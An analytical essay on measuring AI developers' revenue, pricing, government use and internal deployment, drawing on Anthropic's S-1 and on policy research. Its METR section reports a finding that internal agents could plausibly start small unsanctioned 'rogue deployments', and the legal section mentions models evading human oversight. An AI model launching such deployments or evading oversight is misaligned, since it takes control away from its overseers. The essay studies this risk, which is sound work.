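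Adjusting the figures makes them only partly comparable. Subtracting the partner fees from Anthropic's revenue gives the money that reaches Anthropic, which is closer to what OpenAI reports. But Anthropic may have to pay for running the model out of its 84 cents, while Microsoft may already have covered that cost before OpenAI receives its share. To compare what customers spend, one would keep Anthropic's figure and scale OpenAI's Azure revenue up to the full price of the sales. That requires knowing OpenAI's Azure revenue and its share of each sale, which OpenAI, as a private company, doesn't have to publish.

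Net reporting also makes revenue a poor guide to usage when customers switch channels. If OpenAI's customers moved $100 million of spending from its own API to Azure, OpenAI's revenue would fall by $80 million at the hypothetical 20% share, even though usage stayed the same. If Anthropic's customers moved the same amount to Amazon, Anthropic's revenue wouldn't change, but its expenses would rise.

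Analysts who add up AI revenue across the industry also risk counting the same spending twice. If Microsoft books the full $100 of the invented Azure sale and OpenAI books its $20, their combined revenue is $120, although the customer spent $100. For Claude on Amazon, the total is at least $116, because Anthropic books the whole sale and Amazon books at least its fee.

### Testing run rates against filed revenue

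A run rate is recent revenue, usually of one month, scaled up to a year. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a research page by a software vendor, run rates were the only revenue figures Anthropic itself had published before its S-1. In May 2026, Anthropic put its run rate at over $47 billion, which outsiders could not check at the time.

Revenue from April to June was $11.555 billion, according to Rijo. Four times that is $46.2 billion, within about 2% of the announced figure.

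The date fits too, which strengthens the match. A run rate of $47 billion means revenue of $3.9 billion in a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter, $3.9 billion in the second and $5.7 billion in the third. Because revenue was growing fast, April was probably below the second-quarter average, May close to it and June above it. If April's revenue had been $3.9 billion, May and June together would have shown no growth, just before a quarter in which the monthly average rose by almost half. The announced figure therefore probably describes a few weeks in May, and it is about what one would expect from the accounts.

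This agreement is good evidence that Anthropic did not pick an unusually strong week or count money that its accountants later refused to recognise. It can't settle the dispute with OpenAI, because both figures presumably include the cloud platforms' fees and would agree even if those fees inflate them. Deducting fees at the first-half rate would reduce the May run rate to about $39 billion.

The match also does not make a run rate a sound forecast. The gap between a run rate and revenue already earned is very wide for a company growing this fast, as the figures around the end of September show. The 12-month figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi. The run rates come from Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, which cites the filing.

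| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the 12 months to September 30, 2026 | $35 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue times four | $68 billion |
| Run rate at September 30 | $71 billion |
| Run rate at October 31 | $81 billion |

At the end of September, someone could have quoted Anthropic's "annual revenue" as either $35 billion or $71 billion. The September run rate is 5% above four times third-quarter revenue, which is consistent with revenue still rising during the quarter.

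The $10 billion jump in run rate in October is worth treating with a little caution. It means that monthly revenue was about $0.8 billion higher than in September. If Anthropic multiplies a calendar month's revenue by 12, the extra day in October accounts for about $2.4 billion of the jump. If it scales up from daily revenue, the extra day makes no difference. One month is also a short period for a business whose customers mostly pay by usage. According to Reuters, usage-based payments made up about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, against $789 million from subscriptions. A holiday or a large one-off project can therefore move the run rate more than it could at a company that relies on yearly subscriptions.

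The words "annualised" and "recurring" also suggest a commitment that most of these customers have not made. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed commitments to its suppliers with customers who can leave at any time. A run rate of $81 billion is what Anthropic would earn in a year if every customer stayed and kept spending the same amount.

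### A quarter of revenue from five customers

Five customers accounted for about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no single customer for more than 10%, according to Financial Express. The largest therefore brought in between 5% and 10%, or about $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion. In 2025, two customers brought in 12% each. Revenue has since become less concentrated, with the two largest customers now accounting for at most 20%, down from 24%. Anthropic did not name the five, and many customers could cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

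These percentages depend on who counts as a customer. The three clouds together brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so at least one of them must have handled 16% or more. Since no customer reached 10%, Anthropic is evidently counting the companies that use Claude through the clouds, not the clouds themselves. That follows from its view that it is the principal. If it treated the cloud as the seller, the cloud would be its customer, and Anthropic would have to report at least one customer well above 10%. Both figures matter to an investor worried about losing a single business partner.

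According to Rijo, Anthropic also reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 of revenue over 12 months, including more than 1,900 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. If each had spent only the minimum for its bracket, they would have brought in about $5.2 billion in total. The five largest customers alone brought in around $8.3 billion in nine months. Anthropic has a broad customer base, but most of the money comes from far fewer than 11,900 companies.

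Customer concentration also affects usage studies. Every record has equal weight in Anthropic's samples of API traffic, so a few very large customers can shape the results. Suppose that half of an API's traffic is coding, and that one customer with 10% of the traffic uses it only for coding. If that customer moves to a rival, coding falls to 44% of the remaining traffic (40 units in 90), although no other customer has changed anything. If it moves to a cloud platform instead, the published share also falls to 44%, but Anthropic loses no revenue. Readers of a usage study can't distinguish either case from a real change in what people do with AI.

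### List prices and the prices customers pay

Developers publish list prices for their APIs, usually in dollars per million tokens. Large customers often negotiate lower prices in private contracts, along with terms on data and where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Effect on studies of use | Effect on price series built on list prices |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated discount | None | The real price is lower than the listed one |
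| Zero data retention | Tokens counted, content missing | None |
| Private installation | Content missing, often tokens too | There may be no price per token |
| Classified work | Everything may be missing | The price may be secret |

Discounts are the least visible of these because the list price stays the same and looks like the market price. Suppose a developer keeps its list price at $10 per million tokens for two years. In the first year, 20% of its volume goes to customers with a 30% discount, so the average price is $9.40. In the second year, 60% of its volume goes to customers with big contracts and a 40% discount, so the average price is $7.60. A series of list prices would show no change, even though customers paid 19% less per token on average.

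The same gap distorts estimates of usage based on revenue. An analyst can estimate how many tokens a developer processed by dividing its API revenue by the list price. But if customers paid on average 25% less than the list price, the developer processed a third more tokens than estimated. The estimate is even further below the true number if revenue from cloud sales is counted after the cloud provider takes its share.

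Customers' own records can give a more accurate picture of prices. In Ramp's pooled records for October 2026, tokens grew much faster than spending, and the average price per token fell by about 21% in a month. Some firms may have negotiated better rates, but a move to cheaper models or a larger share of cached input would also lower the average, so the cause can't be determined from that figure alone.

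Even an accurate price per token doesn't show how many tokens a task takes. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that its model Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. A price list would show only the lower price.

Cloud resale adds another private price. Reuters reports Anthropic's warning that cloud providers can see its pricing and commercial terms, and could use that knowledge when they decide how hard to sell its models. Apart from Anthropic, the companies that know most about what Claude costs in practice are therefore three of its competitors, which have no reason to publish that information.

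### Contracts that take the content out of view

Under a zero data retention contract, a customer's use counts toward the provider's revenue, and usually its token total, but the content stays out of the provider's studies. A hospital might insist on such terms to protect patients' records, or a law firm to protect clients' secrets. The provider could categorize the requests only as they came in, and only if the contract allowed it.

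The effect on a study depends on how much these customers differ from the rest. If 30% of a provider's API traffic falls under such contracts, and coding makes up 30% of that traffic and 55% of the remainder, the study would report 55% when the true share is 47.5%. Hospitals and law firms probably do less coding than software companies, so leaving them out would raise the published share. But a software company may also demand these terms to protect its source code, and leaving it out could lower the share. An outsider who doesn't know which customers have signed can't tell whether the published share is too high or too low.

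The terms can also affect which models people use. In a commentary, thezvi lists data retention for Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, and notes that Anthropic discusses the matter in its S-1. This is one commentator's explanation, alongside others such as the reception of Anthropic's other models. If a provider requires retention for its newest model, customers who can't accept that must stay with an older one or go elsewhere. The newest model's traffic would then come disproportionately from customers whose data the provider may study, so a study of that model would describe those customers better than it would the provider's customers as a whole.

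In a private installation, the model runs on machines that the customer controls, or in a part of a data centre set aside for the customer. If those machines have no connection to the developer, the developer receives neither requests nor token counts. Its published figures may include only a licence fee, which counts as revenue however often the customer runs the model. There may also be no price per token to include in a price series. Open-weight models leave similar gaps in the data, but with a private installation the developer knows who has the model and is paid for it.

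Large organisations often want several of these terms together, such as a discount, no data retention and their own installation. The usage that is hardest to study may therefore also be the furthest from list prices, though nobody can measure how strong the link is without seeing the contracts.

### Government and classified work

The US government publishes more about its use of AI than most private customers do. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. In the 2024 round, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses. An entry typically gives the system's purpose and how far along it is, and may state whether a contractor built it.

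The inventories show the variety of AI uses better than their volume. An agency that gives a chatbot to 50,000 employees may list one use, and so may a five-person office that uses a small model to sort letters. An analyst can count entries to see which agencies are experimenting and what for, but can't learn much from the count about how many tokens they consume or which developer's models they use. The model may also be part of a larger product that carries another company's name.

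Federal contract records on USAspending.gov list the agency, the company that won the contract, the amount committed, dates and a short description. But agencies often buy software through resellers or as part of a wider cloud contract, and the record then names the reseller or the cloud company. A search for "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" misses these sales, much as Ramp's card records can miss a firm that buys Claude through Amazon.

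Contract amounts can also mislead. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. A price series that included this deal would show chatbot prices falling almost to zero, and a ranking of suppliers by contract value would put OpenAI near the bottom, however many civil servants used ChatGPT.

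Contract announcements often give a ceiling, which is the most the buyer may spend. In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced AI agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The sums the government actually commits appear later, if at all. A $200 million ceiling equals 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Public records are sparser for defence and intelligence agencies, which don't have to publish inventories as civilian agencies do. The contract database releases defence records after a 90-day delay and omits contracts whose details are classified. An outsider can therefore know that the Pentagon has signed an agreement with a developer without knowing which units use the model, for what, or how much.

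The developer may not know much more. Classified work usually takes place on networks cut off from the internet, where a cloud company or the agency itself runs the model, and staff without a security clearance can't read the logs. The developer therefore can't include this use in a study of the tasks its models perform, and a contract may forbid it from publishing even the number of tokens. The payments count towards its revenue, but the total is billions of dollars and doesn't show how much came from classified work.

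At the scale of the 2025 agreements, the sums are probably too small to distort revenue totals or market shares by much. The gap matters more to anyone asking how governments use the most capable models. Studies of chat logs don't capture intelligence analysts' requests, and the civilian inventories describe agencies that do quite different work, so neither is a reasonable basis for guessing.

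## The developer's own use of its models

The developer holds all the records of its internal use, whereas it may see none from a customer's classified work. Outsiders know only what the developer chooses to publish about its internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. A tool that engineers are still building doesn't count, because it isn't yet doing useful work.

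Coding agents are the best-documented form of internal use. A company connects a tool such as Claude Code to its private code and lets it write, test and review changes. Research agents help build the next model. Anthropic reports using Claude to run experiments, generate and process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. Staff also try out unreleased models, so a company may use a model for some time before the public can.

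Internal use can differ from customers' use of the same model. Customers get a version that is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Developers may also let an internal agent read private code, alter experimental code or start training runs. Logs of customer use are therefore a poor guide to how the company uses the model itself.

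The line between internal use and product use is not always clear. Kwon and Casper count Elon Musk's plan for Grok, the model made by his company xAI, as internal use. Grok would process every post and video on his social network, more than 100 million items a day, to match people with content. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per item, that would be 100 billion tokens a day that no user had requested. Another company could reasonably class the same work as part of its product, as Google presumably does with the summaries above its search results.

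### Shares of code

Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. Merged code is code that has entered the company's main codebase, so discarded drafts don't count. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026), a report on the company's amended S-1.

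These two figures may not measure the same thing, so they may not show a real rise of ten points in four months. At the start of 2026, Kwon and Casper cited a recent statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code, which is higher than the company's later figure for May. Claude's share is unlikely to have fallen in those months, so the figures probably have different denominators. One could cover all the code that anyone writes and another only the code that engineers merge. A "contribution" could also be a bundle of changes of any size.

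Anthropic's figures for code volume provide a rough check on the reported share of code written by Claude. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the 20% written by people would be 1.6 times as much as each engineer used to write in total. The later figures are harder to reconcile. Rai reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If Claude's share had been exactly 90%, each engineer would have been writing more than 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. That is implausible, because Anthropic also reports that its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing Claude's work and less time writing code line by line.

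For engineers to have written no more by hand than in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98% (44 parts in 45), which is consistent with "more than 90%." Or the share may count contributions while the volume counts lines, and Claude's contributions may be longer. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how the share and volume are defined.

Attribution is also a problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people and AI systems often produce work together, so a company would have to track which parts came from which. If an engineer rewrites ten of the 100 lines that Claude drafted, the company could credit Claude with 100 lines, 90 or none. The makers of Cursor have proposed a standard for labelling AI-generated code, but it would make companies' figures comparable only if they all adopted it.

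The share of Google's new code that AI generates has the same weaknesses. Google reported a share of 50% with its results for the fourth quarter of 2025 and has since reported 75%. A share also stops being informative as it nears 100%, because from 75% it can grow by only a third, however much more the company uses its models. Google's staff, by contrast, increased their daily token use about sixfold between March and May 2026.

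### Research that Claude "leads"

The share of AI-written code can be high even when people make all the important decisions. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure something closer to control by estimating how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may be too generous to other versions of those models or give too much credit to whoever wrote most of the text in a record. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. But if the company changed the rating model during the year, as it did between two editions of its Economic Index, part of the rise could come from that change.

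The result also depends on how one weights the work. Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 tasks, and AI leads 26 of them. If each of those takes a day and each of the others takes ten days, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the working time. AI's share of the time could instead exceed its share of the tasks if it led the longest ones. The index is still more useful than a share of code for judging whether people remain in charge of research, provided Anthropic keeps the method fixed.

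Anthropic has also reported that about 30,000 agents run at once on its most-used internal platform. Agents differ greatly in how much they do, and one waiting for a test to finish uses no tokens. If they wrote an average of ten tokens a second each, they would produce about 26 billion tokens a day, and at 100 a second about 260 billion. These speeds are assumptions, and the count alone can't narrow the range. It also leaves out every other internal platform.

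| Published figure | Kind of number | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, May 2026 | Share | Volume of code; tokens used |
| Claude wrote over 90% of codebase contributions, September 2026 | Share | The same, and the size of a contribution |
| Code per engineer over 45 times the 2024 average | Multiple | The 2024 average; number of engineers |
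| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 | Share | Total amount of work |
| About 30,000 agents at once | Count | Tokens or compute per agent |
| Internal Claude use up over 250-fold, January to September 2026 | Multiple | A dollar or token amount for any month |
| AI generated 75% of Google's new code | Share | Volume of code; tokens used |
| Google staff processed over 3 trillion tokens a day, May 2026 | Volume | Which tools and agents the count includes |

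Only Google's staff figure gives a volume of tokens.

### Internal use at list prices

The 250-fold increase in the table is in dollars, not tokens. Rai reports that Anthropic valued its internal use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. In April 2026, this value exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay, for the first time.

The comparison sets the retail price of Claude's internal use against the cost of Anthropic's payroll. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. If internal use costs about the same to run, its cost would have had to be nearly seven times higher in April to match the payroll. Leaving out share-based pay also makes the payroll figure smaller, perhaps by a lot at a company whose value has risen this fast. So it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic was spending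 more on Claude's labour than on its employees' in April.

List prices can still give a rough estimate of the sales Anthropic gives up when it runs its own models internally. Anthropic reports that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had available, so running an internal agent probably means turning away some paying work. The estimate is probably too high, because large customers negotiate discounts and cloud platforms keep a fee.

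A 250-fold rise over the eight months from January to September works out to doubling every month. Some of the rise may come from a move to more expensive models, which raises the dollar value without any increase in tokens. Rai's report doesn't give the value for any single month, but we could estimate it with one more number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that personnel expenses in April were $100 million and that internal use doubled every month.

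| Illustration | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use at list prices | $790 million | $3.2 billion |
| Cost of running it, at 15 cents per dollar | $120 million | $480 million |
| Share of Anthropic's compute spending | 1.3% | 14% |

The September share uses the monthly average of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts at $10 billion. If the payroll were twice as large, every figure in the table would double. Monthly growth may also have been uneven, but if it was anywhere near steady, almost nine tenths of the internal use between January and September came after June, and a figure for the first half of the year is a poor guide to internal use by the autumn.

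Anthropic has more reason to be careful with these numbers than with numbers in a blog post, because they come from a registration statement. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its business claims when reviewing its filing. But a registration statement is also a sales document. Anthropic presented internal use to investors as a gain that compounds with each new model, so it had an incentive to choose measures that grow quickly.

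### The compute split in the S-1

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute (mainly chips, data centres and power) and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, according to the filing. Tom's Hardware estimated how the rest was divided.

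| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of the total | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% | S-1 |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | At most 27% | S-1 amount; share by Tom's Hardware |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

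Serving customers is "at most" 27% of compute, presumably because the cost of serving them can include other things, such as customer support.

Anthropic reports training, research and internal use together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total is internal use. On these figures alone, it could be a small part of the $5.93 billion or most of it. The combined category grew nearly fivefold in a year, from at least $1.20 billion, and its share of compute rose from about half to two thirds. Either larger training runs or more agents could explain all of that growth.

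The split also depends on accounting choices. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split. A chip might answer customers' requests during the day and run research agents at night. The figure for each category then depends on how the company divides the cost of the chip's idle hours.

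Internal use may not belong to a single category. Anthropic reports that its sales and operations teams use Claude, as do its engineers. It could defensibly charge that use either to research and development or to the teams themselves.

Anthropic's total compute spending was $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. The amendment of November 10 lists a further $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer. Investors know how much computing power Anthropic has promised to buy, but can't tell how much of it will earn revenue directly.

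### Proposals for measuring internal use

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research, and two of them would help fill this gap. Under metric 12, the distribution of compute, a company would report how much computation it devotes to each stage of training, to evaluation, to experiments, to internal inference and to serving customers. Internal inference is the company's own running of finished models, including as coding and research agents.

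The comparison between internal and external inference matters most. If a company's internal inference grows from 5 units to 20 while its customers' use grows from 50 to 200, both have quadrupled, which looks like ordinary growth. If customers' use had only doubled, to 100, internal inference would have gone from a tenth of external inference to a fifth, and the company would probably be relying more on its own models. The ratio can also rise because customers leave, so a reader needs both amounts.

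Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high, because companies already track compute closely to plan their spending. The main difficulty is sorting the jobs. They suggest software that tags each job as it enters a computing cluster, and a classifier for the logs of internal agents and chats. Outsiders can make rough estimates from spending, but without fine detail.

Some work would be hard to classify. When Claude generates text to train its successor, the computation is inference, but its purpose is training. A research agent might use $50 of inference to plan and launch an experiment that costs $50,000 to run. The company would record most of the spending under experiments, even though a model had done all the work that a researcher used to do. Internal inference could therefore stay a small part of compute while AI took over much of the research.

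Metric 13, the capital share, avoids that problem by looking at money:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

If AI replaces researchers, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues think the split between them is easy to calculate, since companies already record the two separately for budgets and tax.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the capital share. Its revenue in the first half of 2026, plus its operating loss, minus the cost of serving customers and of sales and marketing, leaves about $11.4 billion for research, development and administration. Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use is 52% of that. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives 57%, so the ratio didn't rise in a year when Claude took over most of the company's coding. Both percentages are probably below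 the true capital share, because administration is in the denominator, so they can't establish a trend. Other changes could also easily hide one. For instance, share-based pay may have raised staff costs as Anthropic's valuation climbed, which would lower the capital share. Chan and colleagues give examples of changes that would raise it, including bigger training runs and more expensive chips.

They recommend using several metrics together for this reason. A rising capital share would be more informative if the research staff were also shrinking, or if records showed that researchers spend their days reviewing AI output.

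*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers disclosure more broadly. It sorts what a developer should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. Chan and colleagues want to know how fast research is being automated, while this paper calls for evidence that the models a company runs internally are safe. Usage matters for safety because a mitigation that works for 50 agents may not work for 30,000. The framework could apply to both public documents and private reports to regulators, so a company could tell a regulator its token volume without publishing it.

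### METR's inspection of four companies

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has already tried a private inspection with a public report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Most outside evaluations test a particular model around the time of its release. METR assessed the companies, and designed the pilot so that it could repeat the exercise periodically, whatever they had released.

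Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and the raw text of their reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how quickly its work was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what non-public information it could disclose, and wrote the public report.

METR examined whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

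The public summary gives this judgement but doesn't report the volume of internal use, so it can't fill the gaps in the table of published figures. But the pilot weakens the argument that outsiders can't examine internal use. Four competitors let the same organisation see confidential information in the same month, and none had the right to approve the public report as a whole.

METR says that a company could leave the pilot unannounced until it had approved its non-public information for the report, so readers can't be sure that only four companies took part at the start. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR pointed this out only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons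 between companies. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected these choices.

These limits probably matter less for METR's overall judgement than they would for a statistic. If one of four companies withdrew, a finding that agents could start small rogue deployments at the other three might well still hold, but an industry total for internal tokens would be wrong by an unknown amount. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose.

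### What the law covers

Most duties in the EU's AI Act begin when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. The Act doesn't use the term "internal deployment", but its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment in the EU can trigger the Act. A model used only by staff in California would presumably not trigger it this way.

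The Act also has research exemptions, which Kwon and Casper read narrowly. One covers systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. They think this fits a model built to study how deception arises in AI, but not an agent that speeds up the development of a commercial model. Another covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Their reading suggests that this wouldn't cover a coding agent helping to build the next model, because the agent itself is already in service, even if the next model isn't. A developer might argue that the agent is part of the next model's development.

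Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude have a separate set of duties, which apply once they place a model on the market. According to Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal agents usually need tools and connections to company software, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in operational internal use would count as placed on the market.

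The same recital also supports a contrary reading, because it exempts a developer's own model when the model serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that books meeting rooms would surely be exempt, but one that writes training code is harder to classify. The developer could argue that its current products would work without the agent, and a regulator could reply that the company's business is selling new models. The first argument would be awkward for Anthropic, which has told investors that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but aren't binding as its articles are, and Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries of the Act as untested.

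California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, have nearly identical provisions that explicitly cover internal use. Both require a large developer of advanced models to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter.

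| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Quarterly, confidential | Quarterly, confidential |
| Reporting of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Registration of developers | None | Before developing or operating a model in the state, then every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For staff responsible for safety risks | None |
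| Volume of internal use | Not required | Not required |

Both laws also require a developer to review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively". A regulator could use Chan and colleagues' metric on compute to set the threshold as a share of inference. However, a threshold based on volume would miss a model that rarely ran but had permission to change the company's security systems.

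### The gaps Kwon and Casper find

The first gap Kwon and Casper identify, uncertainty about scope, consists of undefined words like these. The problem is plainer in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would forbid deploying an advanced system that doesn't comply, but it defines deployment as releasing the system outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore keep a very capable model in-house for years without triggering the ban.

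They also argue that periodic checks suit products with fixed versions better than internal systems. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company has had no obligation to tell anyone if it judged each change too small to report. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, new tools or more computing power can prompt a fresh assessment. This responds better to change than a fixed date does, but the company still decides whether a change was material.

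They are also concerned about information, because an internal system, unlike a product on the market, generates no complaints, reviews or news reports unless something goes wrong. Under the federal bill, regulators could demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask and about what. New York's registration scheme would identify the companies, but not the models they run.

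Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit their plans and results before a product goes on sale. They slightly overstate the case when they write that information flows outwards only when companies choose to disclose it. Anthropic could not have listed its shares without publishing its compute bill, and Kwon and Casper also describe laws that compel reports. But Anthropic chose how to measure its internal use, and private companies do not have to make the filings that a share listing requires.

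They also accept that wider rules would have drawbacks. An agent may be doing useful work while it is being tested, so a law that treats every such use as deployment could burden ordinary research. But a rule that exempted all research would leave out the internal use that Kwon and Casper worry about most.

### Secrecy and security as reasons not to publish

Companies have better reasons to withhold some of this information than the rest. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, since it reveals how much computing power a company has and how productive its researchers are. They note that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing the compute used for their initial training runs. They rate the capital share as only moderately sensitive, because it shows how research spending is structured without exposing any technique.

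A developer that publishes only the ratio of its internal inference costs to its customer inference costs still reveals its internal spending if its accounts show the customer costs. If Anthropic had announced that internal inference cost 20% as much as serving customers in the first half of 2026, anyone could have multiplied 20% by the $2.38 billion in its accounts and got about $480 million. A private company that published the same ratio would reveal much less, because its rivals don't know how much it spends on serving customers.

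Google has nevertheless published its staff's daily token use, which suggests that revealing such a total isn't ruinous. The figure also makes Google look like an enthusiastic user of its own tools. Companies seem most willing to publish figures on internal use when the figures are high and rising, whether the audience is investors, customers or recruits. They might become less willing if regulators began to treat heavy internal use as a reason for scrutiny. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention.

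Security is a good reason to keep much of the information on mitigations private, but a weak reason to withhold usage volumes. A list of what internal agents may do without human approval could help an intruder choose which agent to hijack. A description of which activities the company doesn't monitor would help an intruder even more, while a monthly token total would help very little.

Confidential reporting would partly address the commercial objection. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive metrics privately and perhaps publish only industry totals. With so few large developers, a total may not hide much. If four companies reported and one published its own figure, anyone could calculate the sum for the other three, and each of those three could subtract its own use to get the sum for the other two. If only two companies reported, each could calculate the other's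 figure. A regulator could instead publish a range or a growth rate, which would protect the companies better but give outsiders less information.

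## Which models count towards the capability frontier

Charts of AI progress often plot the best model so far against time. Their makers must decide which models to include and what date to give each, and internal use makes both choices harder. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 but gave access only to selected organisations. The public got its first model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. A chart could date much the same advance to any of those three days, which span 15 weeks.

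### What the main series require

| Series | Models it includes | When a result appears |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Any model with at least four usable benchmark scores | When Epoch AI has the scores |
| METR's time horizons | Public frontier models that METR has had time to test | Once the model is public and METR trusts its estimate |
| ARC Prize Verified | Public models from trusted providers | Within 30 days of release, or of the test if the model is already public |
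| Arena | Public models, and unreleased ones about to become public | Up to two weeks before public access |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model from educational testing, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

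expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end carry little information. This rule can be harder for strong models to meet. Epoch gives the ARC-AGI benchmark a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 72% on it, while Fable 5, at 162.5, should score 97%, which is too high to count towards the four.

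This rule does not require a model to be public. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* indicates that Epoch relies mainly on its own and independent tests, and uses developers' reports mostly for older benchmarks. A model that few outsiders can use may therefore never receive four scores.

Epoch AI uses release dates only to fit a trend, not to calculate scores. The trend is a straight line through the models that led the index on the day they were released. In the data to September 1, 2026, 13 models released since September 2024 qualify, and the line rises by 14 points a year. A model can qualify by a small margin. Fable 5 did so with a lead of 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 Pro, although the 90% uncertainty interval around each score is about six points wide.

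METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR plots each horizon against the model's release date. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers "public frontier language models", but METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases.

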